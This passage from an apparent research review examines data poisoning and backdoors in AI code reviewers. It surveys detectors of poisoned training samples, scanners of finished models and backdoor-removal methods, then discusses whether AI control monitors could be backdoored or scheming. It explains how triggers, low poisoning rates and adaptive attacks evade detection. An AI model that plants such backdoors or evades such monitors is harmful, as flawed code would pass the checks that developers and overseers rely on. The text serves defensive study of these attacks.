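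*EX-RAY* (Liu and Shen, 2021) instead compares the cue with the features that normally distinguish the two labels, and treats the cue as planted if it differs from them. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme on detecting backdoors, still warns that a detector may mistake a natural weakness in a clean model for an attack.

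Whether a cue was planted or arose naturally matters more to an investigator than to a company that runs a reviewer, because either kind lets flawed code through. Retraining a model to give the right answer on known natural cues cut those cues' average success rate in defect detection to about 3%, but this protects only against cues that somebody has found. An attacker also gains some deniability, since a weak planted trigger could pass for an accident of the data.

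### What the attacker pays and gains

Poisoning a reviewer takes far more patience than trying to mislead an unpoisoned one with a pull request, where the attacker usually learns the result within minutes and can try again. Months may pass before a model trained on the poisoned data is deployed, and the developer may discard the data or replace the model in the meantime. Luck matters too, since nearly identical training runs can produce a weak backdoor or a strong one. An attacker who only supplied data might not learn that the poison had failed until the reviewer rejected a pull request containing the trigger.

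Poisoning also leaves more evidence. The bad examples may remain in a stored dataset for years, along with a record of who supplied them. The attacker still has to submit the flawed code afterwards, so the pull request and the account behind it are exposed as they would be in a simpler attack without poisoning.

A backdoor could let through flaws that a good reviewer reliably catches, and one poisoned model might do this for the attacker in many pull requests or at many companies. If the trigger is in the code itself, the backdoor may also survive defences that only clean the text around the code. A separate static analysis tool or an unrelated second model wouldn't share the backdoor. Instructions to look for root causes or reread everything are less dependable, because the poisoned model would be following them. Nobody in these studies tested any of these defences on a poisoned reviewer.

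No study has compared poisoning with these alternatives on the same reviewer, so who would choose it can only be inferred. Poisoning seems to suit a patient, well-resourced attacker who needs a particular flaw to pass a strong reviewer, especially one whose approval merges code without a human reading it. An insider or supplier who can already alter the labels or weights avoids much of the delay and uncertainty. An opportunist who would accept any flaw in any project has little reason to poison a model while reviewers still miss so many flaws on their own.

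## Finding poisoned samples in training data

A company that trains its own reviewer can search the training data for poisoned examples and delete them before training. If these searches usually succeeded, the first half of premise 5 would be false, and few poisoning attacks would produce a working backdoor.

People are unlikely to spot poisoned samples by eye. Li and colleagues asked ten computer science students to rate how natural functions looked, on a scale from −1 to 1, with about 30 seconds for each. Functions whose identifiers the attack had renamed averaged 0.836, and clean functions averaged 0.852. Researchers have therefore built automatic detectors, which they judge by three measures. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the detector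 flags. "Clean" means unpoisoned here, so a clean function may still contain a flaw.

### Comparing the model's internal representations

Before a model gives a verdict on a function, it converts the code into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Poisoned examples have a trigger in common, so their representations may all differ from the rest in the same direction. Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues developed for images in 2018, is a method for finding that direction. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the steps:

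1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, compute each one's representation *R*(*x*), and subtract the average, *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², which grows with its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times as many as the defender believes are poisoned.

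Versions for code often use ten directions instead of one, because code varies in more ways than a single direction can capture, and some of that variation is unrelated to poisoning. When Le and colleagues used CodeBERT's representations, the poisoned functions that the method missed were longer and more complex than those it caught, but they were shorter and simpler with CodeT5's.

Activation clustering uses the activity in the model's last hidden layer. A poisoned model classifies a clean function as sound because of its code, but classifies a poisoned one as sound because of the trigger, so the two should produce different activity. The defender compresses each example's activity to a few numbers, then uses an algorithm to split the examples with each label into two clusters. If one cluster is small enough, the defender deletes it as poison.

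The algorithm produces two clusters even when the data contains no poison. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) ran several versions of the method on a clean dataset. The best version wrongly flagged 1% of the examples, and the worst flagged 61%.

### Tracing verdicts to particular words

Li and colleagues, who created the CodePoisoner attack, also built a detector called CodeDetector. Given a model trained on the suspect data, it uses an attribution method called integrated gradients to measure how much each word in a function influenced the model's prediction. It then inserts each influential word into every function in a test set. If the model's accuracy falls by at least 30% of its original value, CodeDetector treats the word as part of a trigger and deletes every training example that contains it.

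Li and colleagues tested CodeDetector on datasets in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. When the triggers followed simple rules, such as renaming an identifier, it found every poisoned example, with precision between 73.5% and 89.4%. When a language model had written a different trigger for each example, recall fell to 40.8% and precision to 37.7%.

If 200 of a dataset's 10,000 examples were poisoned with the rule-based triggers, CodeDetector would delete all 200 along with 24 to 72 clean examples. With the model-written triggers, it would delete 82 poisoned examples and 135 clean ones. Losing 135 of the 9,800 clean examples, or 1.4%, would hardly affect the finished model. The 118 remaining poisoned examples are the bigger problem, since tens to hundreds of bad labels may be enough to backdoor a fine-tuned reviewer.

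Another team could not reproduce even CodeDetector's good results. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tool from its published description and report recall of 0% on three tasks and at most 3.33% on a fourth in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*. They attribute this to triggers made of several words. In one test, a complete trigger reduced a clone detector's F1 score to zero, but no single word from it lowered the score by more than about 0.01, so testing words one at a time did not reveal the trigger.

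The 30% threshold also looks too high for Devign, the defect dataset. If a trigger made the model pass every function, accuracy would still be about 50%, because roughly half of the functions are sound. Accuracy starts at only 63% and would have to fall to 44% to reach the threshold, so CodeDetector would miss even a perfect trigger. The figures from the re-run also need some caution, because on one task the range of false positive rates for CodeDetector is identical to that for the team's own method, which suggests a copying error.

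### Looking for code that reads unnaturally

Code is repetitive, so even a simple statistical model can often predict the next word, but an inserted trigger tends to be harder to predict. ONION, a detector designed for ordinary text, deletes one word at a time and flags the word if the rest becomes easier to predict. It works poorly on code, where many legitimate names are also hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' tests, with 2% of examples poisoned, its precision was 2.1% on renamed identifiers and 0.4% on model-written triggers, compared with 2% for flagging examples at random.

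KillBadCode, introduced in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), looks for trigger words that make code harder to predict. The defender first trains a small model to predict each word from the three before it, using about 2,000 functions known to be clean. KillBadCode then removes each word in the suspect data, one at a time, and records how much easier the remaining code becomes to predict. It adds up each word's scores across the dataset because a trigger scores repeatedly in many functions, while an odd but legitimate name may score highly in just one. Finally, it takes the ten words with the highest totals and deletes every example that contains any of them.

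Detection worked less well with larger language models. On one poisoned version of Devign, using the small model flagged 3.81% of clean functions, while using CodeLlama, a large language model for code, flagged 92.87%. Yuan and colleagues think larger models use so much of the surrounding code that one strange word hardly affects their predictions.

The next table gives average results on Devign with 1% poison and five kinds of trigger. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

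| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Clean functions lost per poisoned one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 27% | 26% | 95 |
| Spectral signatures | 26% | 13% | 50 |
| ONION | 25% | 69% | 273 |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 10% | 10 |

Activation clustering flagged poisoned and clean functions at almost the same rate, so it did little better than chance. KillBadCode caught every poisoned function, but when 1% of the data was poisoned it also flagged ten clean functions for each poisoned one, which is a precision of about 9%. Its published precision on this dataset is about 90%, which can't be right for data with so little poison but roughly fits a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned functions.

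Deleting so much clean data reduced accuracy only slightly in this case. A CodeBERT detector trained on the remaining data was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for one trained on the original clean data. The trigger succeeded against this detector 34% of the time, close to the 31% that resulted from the unpoisoned detector's ordinary errors.

Yuan and colleagues' newer version, DetBadCode, adds two filters to reduce false alarms. One clears a suspect word if it appears about equally often under both labels, since a trigger should appear mostly under the attacker's label. The other does not flag a function if removing the word would break the code or change its meaning. The false positive rate on Devign fell from 14.9% to 2.0% when the triggers were randomly generated useless statements, and from 23.4% to 14.4% when they were renamed variables. Recall stayed at 100%. Removing about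 219 poisoned functions would still discard roughly 440 clean ones with useless-statement triggers and 3,100 with renamed variables.

DetBadCode also has difficulty detecting model-written triggers, although it performs far better than CodeDetector. It caught 94.2% of them and wrongly flagged 23.5% of clean functions. At those rates, filtering Devign with 1% poison would delete about 5,100 clean functions and leave about 13 poisoned ones. Lee and colleagues planted a backdoor with 21, but nobody has tested whether these 13 would be enough.

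The approach also depends on a clean reference set. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of it, or ten functions in 2,000, recall fell from 100% to 0.11% because the small model had learned to treat the trigger as normal. How the software splits code into words matters almost as much. With CodeBERT's method, which splits code more coarsely, average recall on Devign was 8.4%.

Some triggers contain no strange word. Yuan and colleagues expect DetBadCode to be less effective against triggers that change coding style or structure, which would include the rewritten patterns that Ye and colleagues used. DetBadCode also can't find triggers outside the code, such as in comments. This is a serious limitation for AI code reviewers, because their training examples may include titles, descriptions and discussion as well as code.

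These detectors also don't reliably deal with natural backdoors, which are cues that a model picks up from honest data. Because nobody planted these cues, deleting planted examples can't be expected to remove them. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that most existing defences, including activation clustering and KillBadCode, did not help consistently across tasks and models.

### A few examples in a large dataset

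In most of these tests, 1% or 2% of the data was poisoned, but attacks can succeed with far less. Wang and colleagues ran spectral signatures on two of their datasets, one with 8 poisoned functions among 10,000 and the other with 20 among 300,000. The method caught none of the poisoned functions. In the smaller dataset, poisoning 8 functions had given one of the models a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

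The method was given the true poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. But it flagged only about 12 functions in one dataset and 30 in the other, 1.5 times the number poisoned, so the test doesn't show whether flagging more would have caught some of the poisoned functions. The method also required too much computation to be practical on the larger dataset, because the computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

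Other detectors also fail when little of the data is poisoned. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned samples when they made up 0.5% of the data. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested models that look up existing code for a code-writing model to use. With ten poisoned examples, every attack was effectively undetectable because there were too few to form a recognisable pattern.

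Even a detector that recognises such rare poison has a base-rate problem. If a share *π* of the data is poisoned, a detector with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* has a precision of *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*). Suppose it catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is better than any result above for model-written triggers. The calculation below applies these rates to two hypothetical datasets, each with 250 poisoned examples.

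| | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples flagged | 238 | 238 |
| Clean examples flagged | 98 | 9,998 |
| Precision | 71% | 2.3% |
| Poisoned examples missed | 12 | 12 |

In either case, a developer could delete every flagged example and lose only about 1% of the clean data. Finding out whether anyone has attacked the dataset is much harder. In the larger dataset, a person would have to read about 43 flagged examples to find each poisoned one. The total number of flags is little help either, since a million clean examples would produce 10,000 flags and the poisoned dataset produces 10,236.

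A company that fine-tunes a reviewer on a few thousand past reviews can find poisoned samples much more easily than a laboratory that searches its pretraining data. The company can feasibly read every example a detector flags and trace the bad ones to whoever supplied them.

False alarms are also common in detectors for other coding tasks. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for backdoors in code search models by rewording queries and checking how much the results changed. Its average precision was 19%, and its F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the best older method.

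### When removing most of the poison is not enough

Le and colleagues argue that the spectral signatures method often looks weak because researchers have copied settings chosen for images. They tested 28 combinations of settings on models that summarise code, using three kinds of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In every run they deleted 10% or 15% of the data, far more than Wang and colleagues did, then retrained the model and tested the trigger again.

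At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual setting of ten directions already stopped all three attacks. At 5%, triggers made of randomly generated useless statements still worked every time under the usual setting, but only 4% of the time under the best one. At 10%, these triggers worked 99% of the time even under the best setting. Using more directions was better at 1%, while using fewer was slightly better at higher rates. Le and colleagues identified the best settings after seeing which ones stopped the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't do.

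This work doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result. These experiments used the Python part of CodeSearchNet, which has about 250,000 training functions, so 1% poison is about 2,500 functions, far more than 8 or 20. A group that large is much more likely to produce a visible direction in the data.

In a further test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, 1% of the original dataset was poisoned. After the detector's deletions, more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean, yet a fixed trigger still worked every time. If the original dataset had about 250,000 functions, the detector had removed roughly 93% of the poison and left about 180 poisoned functions. The success rates for the other triggers are all simple fractions (12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%), which suggests that the team tested only a handful of inputs.

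Recall was a poor guide to whether the attack would survive. Across all the settings, its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of the remaining data that was clean had a correlation of 0.76. Even that share is a poor guide for very large datasets, where a tiny fraction of poisoned data can still be hundreds of examples.

### Poison without a trigger

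Triggerless poisoning gives these detectors much less to find. Improta studied models that write code from a description. The attack replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the description unchanged. Between 5% and 20% of the 1,200 training examples were poisoned.

The spectral signatures method had its best F1 score, 0.34, at a 20% poisoning rate. Even then, it caught only a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of what it flagged was clean. Activation clustering's best F1 score was 0.40. Both methods depend on the poisoned examples having something unusual in common, and insecure code written in an ordinary way may not stand out inside the model.

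Static analysis worked better because it looks for the flaws themselves. With 5% of the data poisoned, the static analyzer Semgrep caught 35 of 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones (58% recall, 30% precision). At 20%, it caught 149 of 240 with 80% precision. Recall barely changed, and precision rose mostly because there were more poisoned examples to find. On fully clean data, Semgrep raised 91 false alarms.

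A reviewer's training data would require a different check. The data should include flawed code, so a flaw suggests poisoning only if the code is labelled sound. A company could run static analysis on all the code labelled sound and have someone examine any that the analysis flags. This might catch crude poisoning, with or without a trigger, but it would miss the flaws that static analysis can't detect, which are the ones a company most needs an AI reviewer to find. None of these studies tested such a check on a reviewer's training data.

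### Attackers who know how the detector works

Most of these experiments used attacks that nobody had adjusted to evade the detector being tested. The "adaptive" triggers in Le and colleagues' work adapt to the surrounding code, not to the defence. Li and colleagues' model-written triggers were meant to look natural to human inspectors.

Yuan and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the detector and chose triggers that made the code look less unusual. Average recall across four tasks fell from 100% to 96.5% against one attacker and 94.9% against the other. On Devign with 1% poison, the detector would miss between seven and ten of about 219 poisoned functions.

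An attacker can't just choose a very common word as the trigger. In a code search test, such a word made the poisoned code look natural but greatly weakened the attack. Ye and colleagues' attack also became much weaker when its triggers were common in clean code. This trade-off helps defenders who look for unusual words, though it may not protect them from triggers based on coding style.

The team that built the detector also designed both attackers, basing them on existing attacks, so they are a mild test. The experiments also appear to have used KillBadCode without DetBadCode's two added filters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understood those filters might design triggers to get past them.

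## Finding or disabling a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a reviewer usually gets the weights without the training data, so they can't search the data for poisoned examples. A customer of a closed reviewer gets neither the weights nor the data. The second half of premise 5 is that these defenders fail to find the backdoor in the finished model.

Ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal a backdoor, because their test cases almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger appears by accident in one function in a million, a company that tests the reviewer on 10,000 functions has about a 1% chance of including it even once, and a single wrong verdict would look like one of the reviewer's ordinary misses. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences, and some triggers aren't words at all. Defenders therefore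 look for side effects of the backdoor, or try to disable it without knowing the trigger.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models that relies on three side effects of backdoors. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next word. In a backdoored model, attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes far less random as it converges on the attacker's response. The second is that language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples, sometimes with the trigger included. The third is that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too.

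The scanner gets the model to output memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them on the three side effects and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and deliberately backdoored. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective, with a low false positive rate, but gives no figures.

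The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft found that triggers for open-ended output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. A reviewer's verdict is short and fixed, which should help. But a reviewer without a backdoor also approves many changes with high confidence, so a confident approval may not stand out as much as a chatbot suddenly repeating one sentence. A trigger based on coding style would be harder still to find, because no single phrase in the memorised text would reveal it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

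Another scan finds the trigger in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fixed all of the scan's settings before testing it on new triggers and on two model architectures not used to develop it. The scan identified the exact trigger in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors, but it was less reliable against attacks designed to evade it. On one architecture, four such attacks each hid the same trigger, which the scan had easily found in an ordinary backdoor.

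### Scanning a model for vulnerable output

CodeScan looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Yan, Arora and colleagues designed it for models that complete code (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). It only needs to send the model prompts and read the results, so it could also work on closed models.

It builds on an earlier scanner, BAIT. Once a backdoored model has produced the first token of the attacker's chosen output, it tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that leads to the same text whatever the prompt.

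BAIT works poorly on code. Unpoisoned models also produce the same output repeatedly, such as a list of all twelve months after a variable called "month". A poisoned model may write the same flaw with different variable names each time, which BAIT treats as different outputs. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted flaw in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

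CodeScan converts each line of output into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure, and replaces names and values with placeholders so that two versions of the same flaw look alike. If one structure dominates the outputs, a separate language model checks it for a class of vulnerability the defender specified in advance. The defender also supplies about 20 ordinary prompts for each class.

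Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models and report more than 97% accuracy. The main experiments used 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, of which 84 were poisoned. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right flaw in 81. It raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. At that rate, if one downloaded model in 1,000 were poisoned, CodeScan would raise about 74 false alarms for each real one. But it outputs the suspicious code, so a person can check an alarm without investigating the whole model.

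Using less poisoned data did not help an attacker evade CodeScan in these tests, because it recovered the flaw even when there was too little poisoned data for the attack to work reliably. Spreading the attack over three differently written versions of one flaw worked better. CodeScan missed one version, although the model seldom produced that version when the trigger was present.

CodeScan would not work on a reviewer without changes. It detects poisoning from the vulnerable code that a model writes, but a poisoned reviewer's harmful output is a verdict such as "safe to merge", which a sound reviewer also gives often. Giving the model the first word of that verdict to complete therefore reveals nothing. The verdict is wrong only when the code is flawed, so a scanner would have to search for inputs that make the model approve flawed code. Yan and colleagues avoided searching for triggers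 because existing search methods tend not to settle on an answer with language models. CodeScan could still be useful for a reviewer that suggests repairs, if the attacker had poisoned the repairs.

### Checking code before it reaches the reviewer

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and look for triggers in the code under review. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the kind of defect detector that CodePoisoner attacked. Its tool, OSEQL, removes one line of a function at a time and runs the detector on what remains. If removing one line reverses the verdict and changes the detector's confidence far more than removing other lines does, OSEQL reports that line as a possible trigger. A person then checks whether the line does anything useful.

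OSEQL found nearly every trigger. With CodeBERT and the best of several settings, it flagged 441 of 442 functions whose triggers had fooled the detector, but also 122 of 448 clean functions (27%). Across all models and settings, it flagged an average of 55% of clean functions in defect detection and 75% of clean pairs in clone detection.

This method can't avoid many of these false alarms, because removing a line changes the program. If the line was a safety check, the detector's output should change. In the defect dataset, 39% of the false alarms were single curly braces, which the 27% figure already excludes.

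Half of the test functions contained a trigger, but in practice almost none would. If one function in 10,000 had a trigger, OSEQL's best setting would flag about 2,700 clean functions along with it. A company that had people check all of them would lose much of the benefit of an AI reviewer.

The triggers in this experiment were also the easiest kind for OSEQL to find, since each was a single line with no effect on the program. A renamed variable may appear on many lines, and a formatting style on all of them, so removing any one line might not change the verdict. OSEQL also needs an extra run for every line of code. For a 55-line function, the 55 extra runs took about 3.5 seconds with these small models, but they would take far longer with an agent that spends minutes on each review.

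CodePurify, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to both find the trigger and neutralise it. It uses changes in the model's confidence to locate suspicious parts of the code, then replaces them with harmless alternatives that a language model suggests. In tests of four attacks on two code models, it did better than four earlier defences. Replacement is risky in code review, though, because the reviewer then judges code that differs from what will be merged. The original code would still have to be checked for flaws that the replacement hid or repaired.

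Some defences monitor the model's output. ConfGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm when a model produces more than ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 99%. This pattern is typical of a model reproducing an attacker's fixed text, and ConfGuard caught nearly all such outputs in most tests, with few false alarms. It may miss a backdoor in a code reviewer, because the verdict may be a single token, which is too short to create the pattern, and the comments around it can vary from one change to the next.

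### Merging models

A defender who alters the model doesn't need to find the trigger. Tong and colleagues tried this on their poisoned judges by merging, which means averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. The merged model has weights *αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*, where *A* and *B* are the weights of the original two, and the team set *α* to 0.5. One judge had learned to give scores and the other to pick the better of two answers. Developers already merge such pairs to get a judge that can do both.

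The table compares merging with two alternatives on the judge with the strongest rare-word backdoor. Before poisoning, that judge's average score was 1.51, and it agreed with GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time.

| Defence | Share of answers given the top score | Average score | Agreement on clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
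| Further fine-tuning | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Merging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the top scores, but the trigger still inflated the average score by more than a point. Merging brought the average score almost back to its original level. The usual explanation is that averaging the model's weights with weights that don't contain the backdoor dilutes it.

That explanation doesn't quite fit here, because both judges were poisoned. Perhaps their backdoors differed enough in the weights to weaken each other, since one had to produce a high score and the other had to choose between two answers. Two code reviewers trained on the same poisoned reviews for the same task might share a backdoor that survives averaging their weights. The published defence results cover only the rare-word trigger, and each comes from 80 questions. When the attacker had the least access, there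 was no backdoor worth removing, and merging lowered agreement on clean answers from 55% to 35%.

*Lethe* (2025) avoids the problem of a shared backdoor by training the second model on a clean dataset less than 10% the size of the original training set. For a code reviewer, that dataset would contain code changes with verdicts that someone trustworthy had checked.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

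A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the correct outputs. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether this would also remove unknown backdoors (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026).

They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or forced one of two fixed sentences. They then removed one backdoor at a time, in 20 training steps, and tested the other seven.

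In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. A control run on the same amount of ordinary text had no effect, so further training alone did not disable the backdoors. But the two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence mostly survived when the other kinds were removed.

To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the model. They then calculated the distance between two removals by adding up the absolute differences across components. The smaller the distance, the more likely one removal was to disable the other backdoor. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95. A defender can't use the distance to predict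 success against an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires an example of that backdoor's removal.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes any an attacker has planted. The results are only mildly encouraging for AI code reviewers. A backdoor that causes false approvals produces a fixed output, so it resembles the backdoors that proved hardest to remove. All eight triggers were also sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore sequences of that kind, and a trigger based on coding style might still work.

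Two other teams have built defences on a similar idea. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants known backdoors so that the unknown one becomes grouped with them inside the model, then trains the model to give normal outputs. After treatment, attacks succeeded 4.41% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

The other defence is to disable the backdoor, and Antipov reported on three ways of doing this in November 2026. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the one designed for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. Li and Kim make several copies of the suspicious model and plant a different backdoor in each. Components that change in the same way across the copies probably link triggers to behaviour, so the method suppresses them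 and then briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its ordinary abilities. Li and Kim found that the link is stored redundantly across many layers, which helps explain why removing one small part of a model may not be enough. According to Antipov, the tests included backdoors that added dangerous fragments to code.

Another of the three methods in Antipov's report steers malicious behaviour into a separate block that the developer can then switch off. It reduced attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, but it has to be applied during training, so someone who receives a finished model can't use it.

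### Cleaning adapters

The remaining method in that report cleans adapters by calculating which directions in their weights carry the trigger's influence and removing them. Antipov reports that attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Adapters suit this kind of repair because the defender can often get the original base model from its developer and knows that any backdoor must be in the adapter.

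*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted base model. It found that a backdoor distorts the direction of an adapter's weights relative to the base, and its method steers the weights back, layer by layer. The method worked against five attacks on three models, and each patch took less than 20 seconds to construct. Because patching is so quick, a company could reasonably patch every adapter it downloads, which would avoid the false alarms that make scanners hard to use. This is only reasonable if patching does little harm to clean adapters. *Plato's Form* (2026) checked for such harm with a different defence, which removes the parts of a model's weights that resemble known backdoors, and found that clean models kept their performance.

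Researchers judge these repairs by whether the trigger still works, which is a serious weakness in the evidence. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reduced attack success to 0% in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by removing one direction from each adapted part of the model, but found that dormant traces of the backdoor could remain. The backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues revived after alignment training raises the same doubt. The researchers could also test their repairs because they knew the trigger. A company that repairs a model without finding the trigger can't measure whether the repair worked.

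### Training a model to report its own trigger

A defender who recovered the trigger could confirm the backdoor, remove it and test the result. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained backdoored models to output their own triggers. Prompting a model for its trigger without this training doesn't work, because the model has learned that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour but can't reliably infer the trigger from the behaviour.

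The team first fine-tuned each model on its original data with the questions and answers reversed, so that it practised inferring the input from the output. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the team added it to ten test prompts and measured the share, *E*, in which it caused the bad behaviour. The reward was (*E* + *EL*)/2, where *L* is a score that favours short triggers. A trigger that never worked therefore earned nothing, however short it was.

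Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, one of which made a model write vulnerable code. Before the second stage, the models' guesses barely overlapped with the real triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap ranged from 54% to 100%. In four of the five cases, the ability to recover the trigger appeared within a few training steps. The team then trained the original models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present, which cut attack success rates from 54–100% to 0–5.1%. This training also lowered one model's score from 86.8% to 70.4% on a test that partly measures needless refusals of harmless requests.

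The method assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. This is a mild assumption for a code reviewer, since the obvious behavior to look for is approval of flawed code. The need for the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, is a larger obstacle. Both the reversed training and the final removal use that data, and the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed training. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tuned its own reviewer and kept the data, but can't help someone who downloaded only the weights.

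The model that wrote vulnerable code also generated many phrases that triggered the bad behaviour even though nobody had planted them. These resemble the natural backdoors found in defect detectors. A company that used this method on a reviewer might therefore find a working cue without learning whether anyone had poisoned the model. It would have good reason to remove the cue either way.

### A theoretical limit on detection

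All these defences depend on the backdoor leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who trains the model can avoid leaving any trace that a practical test would find. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing.

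One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component to an honest classifier that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Without the key, a tester could query the model for as long as is practical and never find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof of this assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. However, it covers only testers who can run the model but not inspect it, and someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

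A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler models than a modern code reviewer, such as networks with a random first layer where only the last layer is trained. The attacker chooses seemingly random numbers for the first layer that contain a secret pattern, and training then proceeds normally on clean data. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

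These results matter most for models from untrusted publishers, because a publisher can choose the weights freely. If the cryptographic assumption holds, testing from outside cannot guarantee that such a model is free of backdoors. Checking where the weights came from is therefore necessary even when a scanner finds nothing.

The theorem does not show that poisoning through data alone is undetectable. An attacker who only supplies training examples chooses neither the weights nor the random numbers, and relies on someone else's training process to create the backdoor. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training on poisoned examples would produce a component that verifies signatures. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoors that Microsoft studied, whereas a signature with one wrong digit fails. That imprecision can help a scanner find a backdoor, but there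 is no proof that a scanner will always find one.

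## What follows for AI monitors that check code written by other AIs

A poisoned reviewer does damage only if every later check also misses the flaw. Premise 6 claims that they all do, but this is especially uncertain when the reviewer is an AI monitor, a model that checks another AI's output for flaws or sabotage. In that case a model also wrote the code, and people may read very little of it.

### Two separate grounds for trusting a monitor

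AI control research studies how to use AI systems safely even if some of them work against their developers. Researchers in this field call a monitor "trusted" when it is unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. A trusted monitor could still have a backdoor if a third party tampered with its training, because a monitor can learn to give a certain verdict in response to a cue without having any goals.

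Trusting a monitor therefore requires evidence that it has no hidden goals and that nobody has corrupted its training data or weights. Evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. A model too weak to plan and sustain a deception probably isn't scheming, but it may still be easy to backdoor, as CodeBERT was with only 125 million parameters. A complete, signed record of a model's training would be good evidence against tampering, but it wouldn't show what goals that training had produced.

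Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how one laboratory justifies this trust. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, monitored employees' use of the coding tool Claude Code and reviewed proposed code changes. Anthropic trusted its evaluator models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved consistently in real use. Both are reasonable evidence against goals that would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, but neither would reveal a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared.

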